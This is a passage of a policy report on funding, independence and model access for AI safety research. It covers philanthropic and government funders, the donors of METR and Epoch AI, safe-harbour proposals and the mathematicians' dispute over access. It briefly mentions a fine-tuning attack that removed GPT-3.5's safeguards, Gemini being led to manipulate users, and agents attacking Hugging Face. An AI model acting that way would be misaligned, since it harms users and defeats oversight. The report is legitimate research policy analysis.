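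The Meridian Institute, a separate body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian closed, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took over. Manifund found no new grants in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to expand it to pay for audits would therefore need new money and preferably a new manager.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more to spend. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the grant programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand the risks of AI. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply,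 according to Manifund. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the money has gone to OpenAI's critics.

A developer that funds research can influence it by choosing which questions to pay for, even if it never alters a result. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, so his programme may fund some uncomfortable work. But its four subjects do not include the concentration of power over AI or whether developers keep their safety promises. OpenAI itself awarded grants to 14 independent projects in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the projects were meant to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April, so recipients can disagree with the proposals, but OpenAI chose the topic.

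Fellowships raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic gives independent researchers money, computing power and mentors, and they usually publish their work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The fellowship is a good way into the field for someone with no other access. But a fellow who hopes for a job at the company is unlikely to propose a study of whether it broke its own rules.

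Developers can reduce these problems by letting someone else choose who receives the money. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, in a $15 million effort to help mathematicians study results produced by AI. Simons will distribute the funding, partly through an open call, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). The companies could fund research on their own safety practices in the same way.

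At least one research group has also reported unfavorable findings about a developer that indirectly helped fund it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which Google contributed, and found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused the same request when someone made it directly. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving and has itself funded FAR.AI, reports that Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. FAR.AI had enough other funding to risk losing Google's support. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

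### Evidence that sponsors influence findings

Medicine has better evidence than AI about how sponsorship affects research, because companies and public bodies often pay for studies of the same kinds of product. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). The review drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

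Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference by the flaws reviewers usually look for. Sponsored studies were about as careful as the others in most respects, and were better at concealing from patients and doctors who received which treatment. But a company can run a careful trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

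These percentages don't apply to AI safety research. A drug trial tests the sponsor's product, whereas much of the research that AI developers fund is about methods, such as ways to interpret what happens inside a model, and it is often unclear which result the sponsor would prefer. The closest equivalent to a sponsored drug trial is an evaluation of a developer's model that the developer pays for, but there are too few of these evaluations, and they share too few measures, for a comparison like Cochrane's. AI evaluators also have no general duty to register their studies in advance, as researchers must for many drug trials, so a developer could commission an evaluation and withhold the result without anyone noticing. We can also learn little from the review about foundations, which may have strong convictions but usually have no product to sell.

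The best-known early study of AI researchers, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), examined their financial ties, not their findings. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

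Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the professors who took industry money reached different conclusions, and a Google grant for work on image recognition may have no effect on what a professor thinks about Google. The four elite universities they studied are also not typical of academia, and much of today's AI safety research takes place in nonprofits that barely existed at the time. The study still shows how common industry money had become by then in the departments that might have produced independent critics.

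In the same year, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, compared technology companies' influence over AI research to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. She argued that academics depended on the companies for data and computing as well as grants, so replacing the grants would solve only part of the problem.

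### Philanthropy

The main reason to prefer philanthropic money is that a philanthropist who does not sell AI loses no customers when a researcher finds something wrong with it. There is now a lot of this money. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. (Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it includes a wider programme.) One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, nearly equals the total for 2024. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

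Coefficient Giving usually looks for recipients itself instead of inviting applications. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends philanthropy's role partly by arguing that governments move more slowly, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. His argument is reasonable in a field that changes from month to month, but this way of making grants means that very few people decide which research happens.

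Schmidt Sciences works more like a traditional science funder, publishing calls for proposals and giving mainly to academics. One of its 2026 calls offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Schmidt Sciences is also slower. According to Manifund, by November it had announced no recipients for any of its three 2026 AI safety calls, although it had expected to decide two of them in the summer.

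Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. It plans to spend $500 million over five years on AI's consequences for democracy, labour, education, security and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them", as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). Omidyar Network, one of the ten, says a separate organisation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, makes the grants from the pooled fund.

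Humanity AI's first grants came to $8 million, and it set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Most recipients got $500,000, about what Brundage and colleagues think the least demanding frontier audit would cost. The grants fund policy research, journalism, legal advocacy and public discussion, but are too small to pay for much testing of frontier models.

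#### Shared opinions and shared donors

Safety funders rely on fewer donors than the number of funds suggests, so a researcher rejected by one fund may find that the next has the same donor. Moskovitz funds Coefficient and also supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Tallinn supplied the rest.

The people who receive the money often know one another too. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a training programme whose graduates make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. An evaluator and the person being evaluated may therefore have trained in the same programme, which helps them understand each other but may also lead them to miss the same things.

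Researchers who depend on a few donors may also be wary of offending them. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because it objected to the recipient's statements. The corporation that runs the fund's grant rounds has said it does not want to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, or to work with people who spread calls for violence. The first rule is vague, and a researcher with an alarming but well-supported result might wonder whether it applied to them.

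In the funders' defence, believing AI is dangerous rarely makes researchers lenient towards AI companies. Redwood received grants from Coefficient and still published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents. The funders' opinions are also becoming more diverse as foundations like those in Humanity AI enter the field, though for now the newcomers have much less to spend on technical work.

#### Wealth that depends on AI companies

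Some safety donors have invested in the companies that their grantees examine. Anthropic said in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had taken part. The Center, now called Macroscopic, plans to give away up to $100 million in 2026, partly for AI safety. All four investors were worried about AI and may have backed Anthropic because it promised to be careful. They may have sold or donated their shares since, but any who kept them would lose money if an evaluator they supported published something that seriously damaged Anthropic.

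Coefficient has adopted a rule to limit this kind of conflict. When it or Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) invests in an AI company, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that neither has a financial interest in the policies it funds. The rule does not cover what other donors own personally.

These conflicts could soon affect much more of the field. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away a tenth each year would provide about $37 billion, although most of it would probably go to causes other than AI. TNW warns that the budget for scrutinising AI would then rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies. It adds that the money would shrink just when scrutiny was most needed, but this is less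 certain because a crash might also slow the development of dangerous models. The more immediate problem is that donors would have to decide whether to fund people who might reduce the value of their shares. A foundation could sell most of its shares early and put the proceeds in a diversified endowment, but the OpenAI Foundation would lose some of its influence over OpenAI if it did.

### Governments

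The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research around the world on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund exceeds £27 million and typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the institute selects. Having the institute choose projects is much better than having a developer choose them, but the programme still depends partly on the goodwill of companies whose models the institute tests.

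In the United States, AI Forge funds university research on understanding, controlling and verifying AI systems. The military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run the program, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI Forge plans awards of about $1.5 million in its current round, according to Manifund. The awards last one year, which is short for a university that has to recruit and perhaps train staff.

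The European Union's AI Office buys some expertise, including advice from METR on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. It has also consulted Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. But Founders Pledge argues that the office lacks the capacity to enforce the AI Act's safety standards and depends on nonprofits that need private money to help it. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of manipulation for a consortium working with the office. Charity is therefore paying for some of the tests that might justify the office's fines, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue.

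Government funding priorities can change under a new government or the same one. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still test models, but an academic planning a long study of discrimination by AI would have been unwise to count on either for money. Voters can at least object to such changes, but they have no say when a private foundation changes its priorities. Multi-year grants would protect researchers from sudden shifts, unless a government cancelled them.

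### METR's donors and rules

METR shows that an evaluator can now grow quickly without charging developers. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was looking for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in the following year, or about $15 million in total. In August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, nearly five times that total, although some of the money may be for later years. METR's *Updates* lists risk assessments, investigations of incidents and tests of the systems that monitor AI agents among its plans for the money.

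METR received its first large institutional grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that donors gave about $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous AI abilities, and that about $17 million of this went to METR. METR has since received money from donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It has also benefited from recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from pooled funds such as Longview's. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a donor, but says it has many donors besides those it names.

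METR deliberately draws on a range of donors. Its *Why donate?* says that support from many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. With many donors, none can expect to get a critical report withdrawn by threatening to leave, unless that donor provides much more than the rest.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy, which founder Beth Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, allowed gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of METR's funding. Under the newer rule, METR gives up potentially large donations from Anthropic's employees, who include some of the richest people who care about AI safety. Anthropic's share sale has made their shares much easier to turn into donations.

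The rule applies to employees but apparently not to investors. Tallinn's fund has recommended grants to METR, and METR also takes money from Schmidt Sciences, so some of its support may come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Excluding every investor would be difficult, since anyone with a pension invested in the stock market probably owns part of Google. Publishing how much each donor gives would be more practical and would let readers judge which interests might matter.

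Free model access is harder to replace than money. With a larger budget, METR could pay the public price for released models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones. METR describes the tokens it gets from developers as "significant", and Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

### Epoch AI's main funder and its paid work

Epoch AI depends much more on one donor. Epoch's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the $50.1 million in listed donations with stated amounts. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $1.2 million, and all other listed donors gave about $1 million. These totals exclude smaller donations, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and fees for paid work.

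Coefficient's share is likely to stay high. In October 2026 it gave Epoch $22.7 million, which appears to be the first instalment of a three-year, $68 million renewal. The renewal will let Epoch roughly triple its capacity. A three-year commitment protects Epoch from losing its income after one unwelcome article, but Epoch will be a much larger organisation when it has to seek another renewal.

Coefficient has no obvious interest in making any one developer look good, but it is expanding partly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Epoch measures how fast AI is advancing, so its critics might look for signs that it overstates the pace. Epoch says it does not lobby or take a position on whether AI progress is good. It publishes much of its data, so other researchers can check its figures.

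Unlike METR, Epoch AI also works for developers. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small pilot for Anthropic, and developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch does not publish its fees. Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors do not subsidise companies.

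Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark shows why researchers should disclose funding arrangements early. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time the company announced its o3 model. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. No one has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but until the arrangement was disclosed, readers could not consider it when judging o3's impressive score. Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

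Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. This makes financial sense but weakens its claim to be neutral, since an Epoch report that lowered expectations about AI could reduce the value of its reserves. A broad index fund would provide some of the same benefit with less of a conflict of interest.

### An institute without industry money

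The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to do research free of technology companies' influence. She had left Google after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. DAIR began with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, according to Biometric Update. Gebru said that if DAIR's research antagonised one of these funders, she would turn to other philanthropists.

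She has had reason to value having several funders, because few large ones support this kind of work. In 2026, DAIR received a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition that includes Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Foundation. Even foundations that want to limit the industry's power often get money that comes from the technology industry. Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay, and the Mozilla Foundation owns a company that earns most of its revenue from a search deal with Google. None of these foundations trains frontier models, though, so their conflicts of interest are much weaker than a developer's.

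DAIR also chooses questions that it can study without a developer's permission. It works with communities that AI affects, and can interview a worker whose job an algorithm controls without asking the company that made the algorithm. DAIR could not have used this approach to find out what OpenAI's agents wrote to one another before they attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI to give them access to that information, and no foundation could have bought it for them.

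## Computing power and model access for outside researchers

Suppose a university group wins a $2 million grant to find out whether a frontier model behaves better when it detects a test. The grant pays for staff and many queries to the model. But to look for signs of test detection inside the model, the researchers need its weights, which the developer does not sell, and enough compute to run them. They also need the developer's permission, because it can close the account of anyone whose tests look like misuse. Money solves only part of the compute problem and does little to help the researchers get the weights or permission.

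### From public chat to training data

How much access researchers need depends on their question.

| Access | What it allows | A question it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Talking to the finished product | Does a chatbot give worse medical advice to people who write poor English? |
| API | Sending thousands of questions automatically | How often does a model give in when a user repeats a false claim? |
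| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on the developer's machines | How much extra training does it take to remove the safeguards? |
| A version without safeguards | Seeing what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How much could it help someone make a weapon? |
| Weights | Inspecting and altering the calculations inside the model | Does the model detect a test even when its answer doesn't mention one? |
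| Training data and earlier versions | Comparing the model with what it learned from | Does a high score reflect ability, or memory of the test questions? |

Outside researchers can produce important findings for little money if they have access to the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They could do this only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to the public, and no grant would have replaced that service if the company had withdrawn it.

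Developers usually sell the first two kinds of access, and sometimes the third. A developer can change or retire a model offered through an API before anyone has repeated an experiment on it. Deeper access mostly goes to evaluators under contract, such as METR. Other researchers can study open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download, without asking anyone. A few organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, publish their training data as well. Open models are enough for much basic research, but findings about them may not hold for more capable closed models that other companies trained differently.

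### Public computing programmes

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and students time on computers that federal agencies and companies contribute. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the programme has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners, and that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new centre to run it.

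NAIRR still has no permanent status. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The CREATE AI Act would establish the programme in law and add "structured access" to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also sponsored the House version. Congress had not passed either version when NSF announced the new centre in September 2026.

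| Programme | Capacity | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | Time on many contributed computers | No permanent budget |
| NSF regional hubs (US) | Up to 10 hubs, not yet built | $100 million |
| Empire AI (New York) | Shared computing for the state's research institutions | State and private money, including $75 million from the Simons Foundation |
| CalCompute (California) | A plan, due by January 2027 | Depends on the legislature |
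| AI Research Resource (UK) | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and smaller machines | £225 million for Isambard-AI |
| EuroHPC (EU) | JUPITER, with about 24,000 GH200 chips, and other machines | About €500 million for JUPITER |

SB 53, the law that contains California's disclosure rules, also requires a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but doesn't fund the cluster itself. NSF's hubs are further along, but their $100 million will mainly pay for coordination, training and course development. NSF expects states, universities, philanthropists and companies to pool the money for the computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $95 million every hour ($210 billion over 2,208 hours).

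New York's Empire AI shows that pooling computing power can work, although the grants for individual projects are modest. The Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers $6 million in total for two-year research programmes that use the consortium's computers.

Comparing Isambard-AI, in Bristol, with xAI's Colossus cluster, in Memphis, gives an idea of the gap. In 2025 xAI said that Colossus had 200,000 graphics processors, mostly of the same Nvidia generation as Isambard-AI's. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and the task is a training run of 10^26 operations, the point at which SB 53 begins to apply.

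- Isambard-AI does 5,448 × 4 × 10^14, or about 2.2 × 10^18, operations a second. The run would take about 530 days.
- Colossus does 200,000 × 4 × 10^14, or 8 × 10^19, operations a second. The run would take about 14 and a half days.

Colossus is about 37 times as powerful as Isambard-AI, and developers have built larger clusters since. Isambard-AI also has many users, so no single project could have the whole machine for a year and a half. The UK government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but the companies are expanding theirs too.

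Public programmes don't have to match the companies' computing power to be useful. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and wants researchers to have wide access to the level just below. In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, she says they need to be "in shooting distance", because otherwise nobody can take an idea from a small test to a large one. A few dozen chips are enough for many studies of open-weight models. But even a researcher with the whole of Isambard-AI couldn't examine a closed model unless the developer handed over its weights.

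### Permission to test

A researcher who tests safeguards often acts like someone trying to defeat them, for example by repeatedly asking a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon. Most developers' terms of use forbid this, and a developer may suspend the account, either automatically or through a moderator, without knowing why the person asked. A suspension could abruptly end a two-year study that depends on the account.

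Legal action is less likely but more frightening. American computer-crime law prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and copyright law prohibits breaking some digital locks. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. But Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned at a 2024 workshop that legal protections for security testing may not cover research on bias, discrimination or harmful outputs.

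Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let them get around safeguards to study AI models. The government refused in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption would not change.

In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. ReadWrite reports that they described a "chilling effect" on people who feared losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. As an example of the climate, OpenAI had accused the New York Times of "hacking" when the newspaper probed ChatGPT for copyright violations. Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). It has two parts:

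1. A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
2. A technical safe harbour, in which the company doesn't suspend researchers' accounts for such work. A university or another trusted institution could approve researchers in advance, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Approving researchers in advance prevents much of this, provided the developer doesn't control who is approved. A safe harbour also doesn't oblige a developer to fix or publicise the problems researchers find, or to give them access to a model it hasn't released.

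Companies have since opened more routes for outside testing. OpenAI gives some researchers up to $1,000 of API credit. In August 2024, Anthropic began paying selected testers up to $15,000 for finding ways around its safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester who could get one of its products to answer ten dangerous questions. These programmes reward useful work, but the company decides what to test and who can take part, and OpenAI made its testers sign confidentiality agreements. At the 2024 workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described three kinds of outside evaluation, and all her examples involved the company's invitation, money or cooperation.

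The European Union's code of practice is closer to the letter's requests. Developers that signed its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or ignore the rules for disclosing flaws. Signing is voluntary, and each developer sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, which it must publish.

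### Article 40 and compelled access

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already obliges some companies to give researchers access. The Act regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these companies to provide data for studying risks to European society, such as illegal content or interference in elections. One access route covers data already public on the platform. A second, which opened in October 2025, covers internal data, such as records of how a platform's algorithm selected what to show people.

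An application for internal data works as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, describing the project, the data it needs and how the team will protect them. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. A national regulator reviews the application, normally within 80 working days. The decision belongs to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many of the largest is Ireland.
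3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides whether to change the request, and the platform has to comply.

This shifts power because a platform cannot reject a researcher for having criticised it. The platform can object only on grounds related to the data, and the regulator decides whether the objection is good enough.

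The route to internal data is too new to judge by finished studies. The older route, which covers public data, has produced much conflict. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A company that cannot refuse access may still delay, complicate its forms or send incomplete data, so researchers need a regulator willing to punish companies that do this.

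Article 40 covers AI chatbots only where they are part of a platform or search engine that falls under these rules, and it gives access to data, not model weights. A similar right for frontier AI would have to let outsiders run experiments without letting them copy the model. Researchers could perhaps work in a secure environment like the ones auditors want. Speed would also be a problem, because eighty working days is about four months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model the researcher asked to study.

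### The mathematicians' complaint

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians found that companies owned the most powerful tool in their field and could choose who used it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent months on related work with a colleague at Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to it. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". They said solving problems was only a means to understanding.

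OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the unpaid Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If they continue, it asks them to publish the prompts, the estimated computing cost and the number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve. Without the number of failures, a reader cannot tell whether a model solves half of the problems it attempts or one in a thousand. The group also argues, in the mathematician Matteo Capucci's summary (Capucci, 2026), that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

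On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times, the company used AGMAI's advice on how to release results but seemed to pay less attention to its request to stop. AGMAI has no authority over OpenAI, so the company could choose which advice to take. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that another organisation, the Association for Human Mathematics, rejected the release altogether and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

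The $15 million programme that the Simons Foundation announced with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October addresses part of the complaint. The foundation awards the money, as AGMAI had recommended, and the companies will also give its grantees access to models and computing. But Anthropic described its $5 million as "funding, compute, and Claude access" (NDTV, *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*, 2026), so some of its contribution is its own product. Even if the whole programme went to explaining OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, it would provide about $21,000 each, perhaps four months of a junior researcher's salary. The companies also control which models they share, and neither said in its announcement whether these would include unreleased ones.

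Leading British mathematicians discussed the problem at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. Ana Caraiani, of Imperial College London, said that no institution in her native Romania could apply to use the models, and that the same was true of most countries. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, ruled out open models as an alternative because they could not compete with the best. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, compared the AI companies with CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a research board with scientific advisers decides who can use the particle collider. He asked why companies should make that choice for mathematics, and by what criteria (Infobae, *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos*, 2026).

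Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, though he thinks the computer-checked version is probably a correct solution. The team could find the mismatch because OpenAI had published both. For a later result, on the Yang–Mills problem in theoretical physics, OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Other mathematicians cannot check the result or build on it.

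Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two objections to the criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, and that machine-made proofs will add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, thinks it naive to complain that corporations have commercial aims, and points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing results. Both make fair points about the medallists' letter, but a mathematician could agree with them and still object to being unable to use the model. Safety is a better defence for the companies. Bridson himself accepts that some secrets are legitimate, such as a way to break the encryption that protects online commerce, and a developer may have good reason not to give hundreds of universities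 access to an untested model.

That defence justifies some restrictions, but it doesn't justify letting the developer pick the researchers. A scientific committee could rank applications on merit, as at CERN, and the developer could exclude an applicant only for a stated security reason. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends a milder version, in which companies, universities and governments form lasting partnerships that mathematicians guide. Safety researchers have more reason than mathematicians to want an independent committee, because a developer may not like what they are looking for.

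### Whether public bodies should train frontier models

A public laboratory could train its own model instead of asking for access. Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls for public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and for public computing infrastructure. A UN scientific panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may have access to AI without practical control over its standards and safety, and advises them to invest in their own computing, according to 24tv.ua's *ООН призывает изменить направление развития ИИ*.

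Switzerland has already built a public model. In September 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training methods and the means to reproduce its training data. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard estimate, which is six times the product of those two figures. That is about a sixteenth of SB 53's threshold. Apertus lets anyone study how training data influence a model, but it isn't powerful enough to show what the most capable models might do.

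A government could afford a single larger training run. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, and would cost roughly $140–210 million at a rental price of $2–3 per chip-hour. The German supercomputer JUPITER could finish it in about four months if it ran nothing else.

Staying at the frontier would be much more expensive. A public laboratory would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments, and it would have to compete with developers for that staff. Leading developers already train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the laboratory would then need a better model within a year or so. The EU plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, half as many as Colossus had in 2025. CERN costs its members somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year,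 a tiny fraction of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. If the laboratory succeeded, it would add another frontier model that could be stolen, and perhaps another competitor in the race.

In return, a public body would decide what to train and who gets access. But it would have no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic released, and its researchers would still know little about those companies' models. A right of access like Article 40's would be a far cheaper way to study those models. Public money seems better spent on models a generation behind the frontier, which are cheap enough to open completely, and on the computers researchers need to study them.

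## How oversight can strengthen the largest developers

Rules meant to check the largest AI companies could help them instead. Compliance may cost smaller competitors more relative to their size. The largest companies may also influence the rules in their own favour, and a favourable report from an outside assessor may quiet their critics without making anyone safer. Some people with these worries want less regulation, while others want governments to break up the companies.

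### What compliance costs a small company

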